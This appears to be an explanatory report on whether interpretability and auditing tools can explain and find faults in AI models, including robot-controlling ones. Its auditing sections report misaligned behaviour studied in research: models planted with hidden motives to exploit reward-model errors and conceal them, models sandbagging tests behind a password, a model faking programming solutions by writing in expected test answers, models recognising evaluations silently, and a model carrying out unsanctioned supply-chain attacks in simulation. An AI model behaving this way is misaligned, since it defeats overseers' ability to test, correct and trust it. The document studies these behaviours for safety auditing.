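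The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the most specific about robots. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within a defined task and space. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data are kept for a year. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also give its operators an understandable account of what it is about to do and why. This requirement sets no test of whether the stated reason is the true cause. A kitchen robot that announced "I am slowing down because your hand is close" might satisfy it even if the arm always slows at that point of the swing.

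## Do the explanations match what the model computes?

A circuit diagram can be wrong in the same way as a robot's stated reason, even if it is short, easy to follow and right about every case in its test set. Researchers usually test a circuit by comparing its output with the full model's on a set of inputs, but two different calculations can agree on all of those inputs, just as $x^2$ and $2x$ agree when $x$ is 0 or 2. Agreement on a single input is especially weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that adding connections can bring a circuit closer to the model overall while making its output on a single input worse.

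The search for circuits adds to the risk that an explanation doesn't match what the model computes. A network with 1,000 parts has $2^{1000}$ possible subsets, and a pruning program searches them for a small one that scores well. With so many candidates, some subset may give the right answers through a computation that the full model doesn't use. In earlier work on images, similar searches found subsets that performed well in networks with random weights.

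### Sparse circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori's 2026 replication of OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows this happening in language models. Drori trained sparse transformers on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, though the advantage was less clear on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models compute.

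One check used a nonsense version of the pronoun task. After a clause about a man, the pruned model had to output "is" instead of "he", and after a clause about a woman, "when" instead of "she". The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The model had no reason to learn such a rule, so the program had probably assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do other things. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, which is mildly reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a real explanation.

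A circuit for the real pronoun task left out an attention pattern. In the full model, one attention head focuses on the name when the model predicts the pronoun. The circuit contains none of the nodes that compute this focus, so its version of the head spreads attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who read the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head takes a plain average in the full model.

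Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was active for questions in the pruned model and helped choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to men's names before pruning and to women's names afterward.

The most worrying result came from a task with two names. After "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", meaning Mia. Every prompt that Drori used for pruning named one man and one woman, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second both gave the right answer. If Leo is changed to Rita, the first rule still gives "her", but the second gives "him".

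The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of these almost always failed when the genders were the same, because they had only the opposite-gender rule. Since all 77 had met the same loss requirement, an examiner who ran the program once couldn't have known from the loss which rule the circuit used.

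Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says the results are only weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. OpenAI's researchers fixed the removed nodes at their average values, but Drori's replication set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori now thinks average values might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

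Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the activations just before the output. Pruning removes most of the nodes that favour the right word, but it also shrinks the activations overall, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They handled two names of the same gender better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem.

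This criticism applies less to OpenAI's bracket circuit than to the others, because the researchers used the circuit to predict failures and then found those failures in the full model.

### Two circuits for one decision

Even a perfect search can't always single out one circuit. Suppose a robot arm has two cameras and must stop when they disagree about whether a hand is present. The signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the left and right cameras detect a hand, and 0 if they don't. The network has four neurons:

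$$A = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \qquad B = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$C = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \qquad D = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The arm stops if $A - 2B + C + D$ is greater than 0.5.

| Left camera | Right camera | $A - 2B$ | $C + D$ | Total | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | moves |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | stops |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | stops |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | moves |

$A$ and $B$ count the detections and give a signal only if there is exactly one. $C$ and $D$ check whether one camera has a detection that the other lacks. Each pair makes the right decision in all four cases with the other pair switched off, so an examiner could present either pair as the circuit.

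The two circuits give different outputs when the camera signals are ambiguous. If both signals are 0.5, $A - 2B$ is 1 and $C + D$ is 0. The full network stops the arm, but an examiner who had accepted $C$ and $D$ as the explanation would predict that the arm keeps moving.

Researchers studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found this kind of ambiguity at every stage of an explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the activations, several algorithms matched perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different sets of activations. Any explanation that works may be enough for an operator who only wants to predict or steer a model, but an accident investigator needs to know which one is true to establish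 a cause.

Standard criteria for a good circuit don't remove the ambiguity. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that a circuit can pass formal tests of being faithful, complete and minimal, yet contain a smaller circuit that also passes all three. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

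*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size found by the same method, and showed that the worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that models may handle different examples of one task in different ways, so a single circuit may not explain the whole task. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group.

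*MechRL* (2026) combines the deletion test, which OpenAI's circuits passed, with two other checks. The circuit should contain the parts people have already identified for the behaviour, and it should work better than a random set of connections of the same size. Drori's nonsense circuit would fail the deletion test because the full model doesn't show the nonsense behaviour. A circuit with the opposite-gender rule might pass if the model uses the same parts for the correct rule.

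### Removing parts in every combination

A researcher who works on a method called parameter decomposition described similar problems in a comment on Drori's post. The researcher suggested that they arise because a program that chooses which parts to remove can pick important parts whose effects cancel out.

In the two-camera network, when both cameras detect a hand, $A$ adds 2 to the total and $B$ subtracts 2, so removing both changes nothing. Removing only $B$ leaves the 2 from $A$, and the arm stops when it should move. A test that always removes $A$ and $B$ together would therefore accept $C$ and $D$ as the whole explanation. The commenter suggests removing random subsets of the parts an explanation leaves out, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage.

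Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this remedy to take a model's weights apart. They write each weight matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction $v_c$, then outputs the direction $u_c$ scaled by that amount. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents miss, and training keeps it small.

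A second network then estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. An estimate of 0 means that the model should give the same output without that subcomponent. To test the estimates, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ and runs the model with the altered weights:

$$W' = m_\Delta \Delta + \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

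A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay. One with an importance of 0 can be fully present, partly present or absent, and so can the remainder. The output should be nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program samples some at random and also searches for those that change the output most. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates together to limit these changes. It also penalises using many subcomponents for one token and encourages splitting up subcomponents that matter on many inputs.

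Testing combinations of components matters because a worthless explanation could otherwise get a perfect score. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each giving the right output for that text alone, and declare all the other components unimportant for that text. This lookup table would have no connection to how the model works. It fails when the supposedly unimportant components are left in, because they interfere with the right one.

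The same requirement should let small explanations combine into larger ones. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one text and another set accounts for its output on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In principle, an examiner could start by explaining single movements of an arm and build up to an account of everything it does near people.

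Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. Some describe computations spread over several attention heads, so the method can analyze attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. The researchers also made a planned change to the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent.

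The explanations are only partly faithful by the method's own test. With random masks, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level that the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. With masks chosen by an adversary, the result depended on how long the adversary searched:

| Steps of adversarial search | Difference from the original output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
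| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0 would mean identical predictions, while 40 means the altered model's predictions share almost nothing with the original's. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a lot.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more resistance than this, but not complete resistance, because a strong enough adversary can break even a good explanation by adding up tiny accidental effects that rarely matter in practice. To limit this, they make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts. They don't yet know how much resistance small explanations need to combine reliably. The model is also less than a quarter of the size of π0's action expert, and they leave vision models to future work.

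### Readable features from untrained networks

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by whether a short description of a feature predicts when that feature will be active. If a good score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control test that kept the trained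 weights but replaced each word with fresh random noise.

A random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a short description will fit it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the later layers, features from trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. They claim only that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found something the model learned.

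In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which is a problem for an examiner looking for a rare fault, such as the arm's reaction to red sleeves.

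Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of each SAE random. When the feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, feature descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of causal editing, these SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. The test might require changing the model's belief about which country Paris is in without changing its belief about which language people speak there. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all did worse, at about 0.6, so learning the directions helps. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

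The editing result is surprising because interventions are usually considered better evidence than descriptions. A possible explanation is that a program learns which of tens of thousands of features to change in this test, so it may find a useful combination even if the individual features mean little. The California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more convincing because the researchers chose features based on what they seemed to mean and checked that the answer changed to match.

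Features can also vary from one SAE to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the SAEs shared just 30% of their features. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Two auditors using different SAEs could therefore find different features in the same robot and both describe them accurately.

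### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation the search for a circuit requires. They analyse MLPs, which are also part of every transformer. A circuit $C$ is sufficient for an input $x$ if it gives the same output as the full model $M$ when it runs alone:

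$$C(x) = M(x)$$

A local explanation has to satisfy this for particular inputs, and a global one for every possible input.

Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for one input. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The global version belongs to a class that is probably harder still, partly because checking a proposed circuit means testing it on every possible input. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

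It is easier to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. An examiner can start with the full network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to that set. The rest of the set may include many neurons that aren't needed. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why popular search methods often find something interesting but leave in unneeded parts and fail on new inputs.

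Small networks avoid much of the problem. The driving controller with 19 neurons has only 524,288 subsets, so a computer could test every one on a set of recorded drives. For larger networks, the search for a local circuit can be translated into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Adolfi and colleagues' results also concern the worst case. Trained networks may have some structure that makes the search easier, though the researchers say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

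These results rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. This is a smaller problem for an audit than the two-camera example, because an explanation can be true without being the shortest. That example shows that a perfect match on a fixed set of inputs can't establish which mechanism produced the behaviour. More interventions can still rule out some candidate mechanisms, as removing $B$ alone did. Developers might also be able to train models with fewer redundant routes to the same answer, which would leave fewer candidates to rule out.

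### Inputs chosen by an opponent

The best test of whether an explanation is right would let someone else choose the inputs. The people who wrote the explanation would first state, preferably as a program, what it predicts for any input of an agreed kind. An opponent who had read the explanation and could run the model would then look for inputs where the prediction fails. The test would use the complete model, so that a circuit couldn't do well merely because pruning had changed how its parts behave. Someone who had seen only the model's past behaviour should also make predictions for the same inputs. If their predictions were just as accurate, the explanation would have added nothing beyond what ordinary testing could provide.

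Typical inputs aren't enough to test whether an explanation matches what the model computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a circuit that explains a model's average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. An opponent would need only a few prompts with two women's names to expose a circuit that used Drori's opposite-gender rule. OpenAI's researchers did part of this kind of testing on the bracket circuit, but they chose the inputs themselves.

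For the kitchen arm, the opponent could vary the gloves, the sleeves and the light at the counter, and the builder would have to predict the arm's speed in each scene before it moved. A wrong prediction would show that the explanation had left something out or was false. A long search that found no wrong predictions wouldn't cover every possible scene, but it would be much better evidence than a perfect score on scenes the builder had picked.

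## Can auditors find faults planted in a model?

Researchers can't measure how often auditors miss dangerous faults without knowing which faults are there, so they plant them. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team tries to discover how. For the kitchen arm, the first team might train the model to speed up near red sleeves, then give the arm to auditors without telling them about the fault.

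In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and auditors try to find it. Researchers can give some auditors only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, and give others white-box access, which also lets them examine the weights and activations. If both groups look for the same fault, the difference in their success rates shows how much access to the internals helps.

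### A model that exploited its graders

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which auditors tried to find a model's hidden motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired that motive. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditors had to work out that the model was exploiting errors in the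 reward models' scoring, rather than only notice that it put chocolate in odd places.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues repeated it later in 2025 with AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. An outside examiner without that data would get much less from an SAE.

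### Models that hide what they can do

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities in a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, and including them made the game harder. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

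A blue team of similar size first had 160 person-hours and wasn't allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real outputs, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do better.

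Probes for deception did better. They correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, so the blue team had no good way to tell which alarms were correct.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and this exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. The team judged two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

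Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging without first detecting it. They also tried SAEs and other probes, with some promising results, but only after they knew the answers. With one blue team and so few models, the game is too small to establish a reliable success rate for any tool.

### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

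Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure such rates. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

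The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and won if any was right, a generous standard. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
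| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated safety tests | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where its training to conceal things may not apply. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words that the auditor chooses. The helper is another language model that generates many varied prompts for the tool. The helper was decisive because the agent used these tools badly by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

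Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easiest models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviours were planted through documents and the training against confession was milder. The rate stayed at about 34% when the behaviours were planted through conversations. After the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

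In one case an SAE clearly helped. When the agent could only chat with the model, it discovered the model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when SAE features about regulation and criticism of governments guided its questions. But two of the black-box tools with helpers succeeded in 15.

The agent, rather than the tools, caused some of the failures. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't follow this good clue and asked general questions about puzzles instead. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may narrow the gap between what the tools find and what the agent uses. Current models are far stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the ranking of the tools may already be out of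 date.

### Putting an activation into words

An SAE gives an auditor a list of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead produces a few short paragraphs of text about a single activation. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

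If $h$ is the activation at one position in a chosen layer, $z$ the verbaliser's description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it picks, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to a closer reconstruction earn a higher reward.

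Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by comparing the error with that of a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If always predicting the average produces an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

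An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each. They first trained both parts on these summaries, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

After that, the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions don't have to be true, and the two parts could even develop a private code. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

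The main attraction of an NLA for auditors is that they don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Engineers who train a probe for "hand nearby" must already suspect that hands matter, whereas an NLA might produce text about sleeves without anyone having asked about them.

### The hidden motive again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Agents with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found text describing the choice as a known bias of reward models.

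NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in either setting. But NLAs gave no benefit when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training. Those agents often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. They mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already noticed to the motive behind it.

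The researchers also had a hint that an ordinary auditor would lack. They built the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer described particular quirks but never the motive. The researchers also changed the grading rules so that evidence from a model's internals counted as proof of the motive. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change makes the results hard to compare with earlier agents' results.

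### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release

Anthropic also used NLAs on faults that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt, and well before the model began its answer. The model appeared to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

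In another problem, the testers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The text also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone, though a different auditor might have read the same text as evidence of an intent to deceive.

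The most useful application may be detecting when a model has recognised a test without writing that it has. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if the NLA's text at any position mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the flagging rate or left it unchanged.

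The measure is rough. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer responses than the model's written reasoning did, probably because it sampled only 50 of several thousand positions.

### Details that the text invents

An NLA's text often contains false statements. The text for a passage about Korean royal records, for example, named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which more training didn't reduce. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring positions.

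They could measure this only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the original text, unlike claims about what the model intended. If an NLA's text for the kitchen arm mentioned a child's hand near a hot pan, it might be right about the hand but wrong that it was a child's. An accident investigator should treat the text as a lead and confirm it by other means, as Anthropic's team did using the training data.

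It is also unclear whether training on reconstruction makes the text truer. In Anthropic's tests, descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Other researchers ran smaller experiments in mid-2026 and judged whether descriptions were plausible given the input. When their NLAs began with plausible descriptions, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, and when they began with implausible ones, it rose only to 0.7%. Much of an NLA's apparent insight may therefore come from the summaries used at the start.

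NLAs are also too slow to keep up with a moving robot arm. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every position in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers can often compare a model with a copy from before the training that may have introduced a fault. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparing versions because people write safety tests only for risks they have already thought of. A comparison can draw attention to a change nobody expected.

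In a 2025 study, Minder and colleagues gave a few tokens of random text to two versions of a model, one from before further training and one from after, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they steered the model with the difference, it wrote text resembling the examples used in the further training. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general aim as agents that could only prompt the model, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

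Shone and Dunlap compare the two versions neuron by neuron, judging each neuron by the passages that activate it and by the words it promotes. They applied this to models with three kinds of planted fault:

- backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the input sets off the behaviour;
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it.

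Researchers found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that use these neurons to uncover the behaviours from the weights. This is particularly useful for finding backdoors. If red sleeves were the trigger, comparing the model before and after further training might reveal a change in neurons related to clothing before anyone had tested a sleeve. The further training mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so descriptions of the earlier version's neurons should often remain useful.

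Neurons were less impressive as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no labels, they would be most useful for faults that nobody has collected examples of.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score low on questions about the subject, so they would pass a behavioural test of whether they had forgotten it. Most of the training methods appear to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

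Repairing a planted fault is a separate problem. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction taken from questions Anthropic had used to detect backdoors worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

### What access to the internals has added

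In the largest comparison so far, varied prompts worked better than any tool that reads activations for discovering that a hidden behaviour exists. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be a simulator that generates thousands of different scenes. Behavioural tests have also found serious faults that nobody planted. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software that the target depends on.

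Access to the internals has helped more with questions that can't be settled by observing behaviour. Anthropic used it to find the cause of the language switching. It has also revealed signs that a model recognised tests without mentioning it, and knowledge that low test scores had concealed. Comparing versions of a model is the main exception to the advantage of prompts, but it requires an earlier copy. If a fault arose during initial training, there is no clean earlier version to compare with.

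### How much a clean audit proves

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually plant them with a short burst of narrow training that changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A natural fault may develop gradually and involve much more of the network. Planted faults can also be harder to find. AISI's red team trained its models to defeat auditors, whereas a model that sandbagged without such training might reveal why in its written reasoning. Planted faults are still useful because nobody can calculate how many faults a tool misses without a known answer. Sheshadri and colleagues vary how they plant the behaviours to address these differences, and advise against trusting a tool that works on only one type of model.

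Auditors in these games also know there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors name the right fault, not how often they accuse a sound model. AISI's game did include sound models, and its blue team initially accused all of them.

An audit that finds nothing can lower the probability of a fault, but by how much depends on how many such faults the audit would catch. Let $q$ be the probability of a fault beforehand and $t$ the share of faults that the audit finds. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains is

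$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q\,(1-t)}{q\,(1-t) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault. AuditBench's success rates would then give these results:

| If the fault resembles | Share of faults found | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Those planted with documents and milder training against confession (best tool) | 86.6% | 3% |
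| The average of all 56 models (best tool) | 58.0% | 10% |
| Those planted with conversations and stronger training against confession (average tool) | 22.2% | 16% |

In the last case, the examiner learns almost nothing from the audit. Even these figures are optimistic, because an audit counts as successful if one guess in ten is right. The examiner also can't know which row applies, since nobody has established which way of planting a fault best imitates how real ones arise.

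## Do the methods work on models that drive robots?

Most of the evidence so far on explanations and planted faults comes from models that write text. Since 2025, several groups have applied the same tools to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots. They can change how a robot moves by editing the model's activations, and they can often tell from those activations that the robot is failing. They have also found that a tool can look accurate on a VLA and still stop the robot from working.

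### What is different about a movement

The effect of changing a model's internal state is harder to interpret in a robot's movements than in text. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside a language model, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The VLA π0.5 outputs each movement as seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Researchers have to choose what to measure, such as the hand's height or the direction of its path, and two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same experiment.

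Small errors can also do more damage in robot control than in text. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced activations in OpenVLA with a sparse autoencoder's approximate copy of them. The copy captured 87 to 96% of the variation in the activations, yet the simulated robot failed every task unless the copy was in the last layer. Like RT-2, OpenVLA chooses each number it outputs from 256 possible values, so a slightly wrong activation can make it choose the wrong value, and each choice affects the next. A version of the model that outputs continuous numbers succeeded 99.2% of the time with a sparse autoencoder's copy in place.

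A robot also changes the scene that it observes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this with the equations of control theory:

$$\dot{x} = f_0(x) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,u^i, \qquad o = h(x)$$

$x$ is the physical state of the scene, and $\dot{x}$ is how fast it changes. $f_0$ describes how the scene changes without the robot, $f_i$ gives the effect of command $u^i$, and $o$ is what the sensors record. The model receives $o$, not $x$. In a kitchen, $x$ includes the weight of the cup and a hand hidden behind a pot.

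Because of this loop, one altered command changes the next image, and then the activations. Activation patching compares two runs on fixed inputs, but on a moving robot the inputs soon stop matching. Some researchers therefore work on recorded images, where they can isolate the effect of an edit but can't tell whether the robot would have finished its task. Others let the robot act and count successes over many rollouts (complete attempts at a task). This measures the outcome, but it mixes the edit's direct effect with everything that followed from it.

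Some properties an auditor might ask about exist only over a whole rollout. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out that the grip a robot will eventually use may not be readable early in the rollout, and that no later edit can undo a choice the robot has already carried out.

### Steering speed, height and the choice of object

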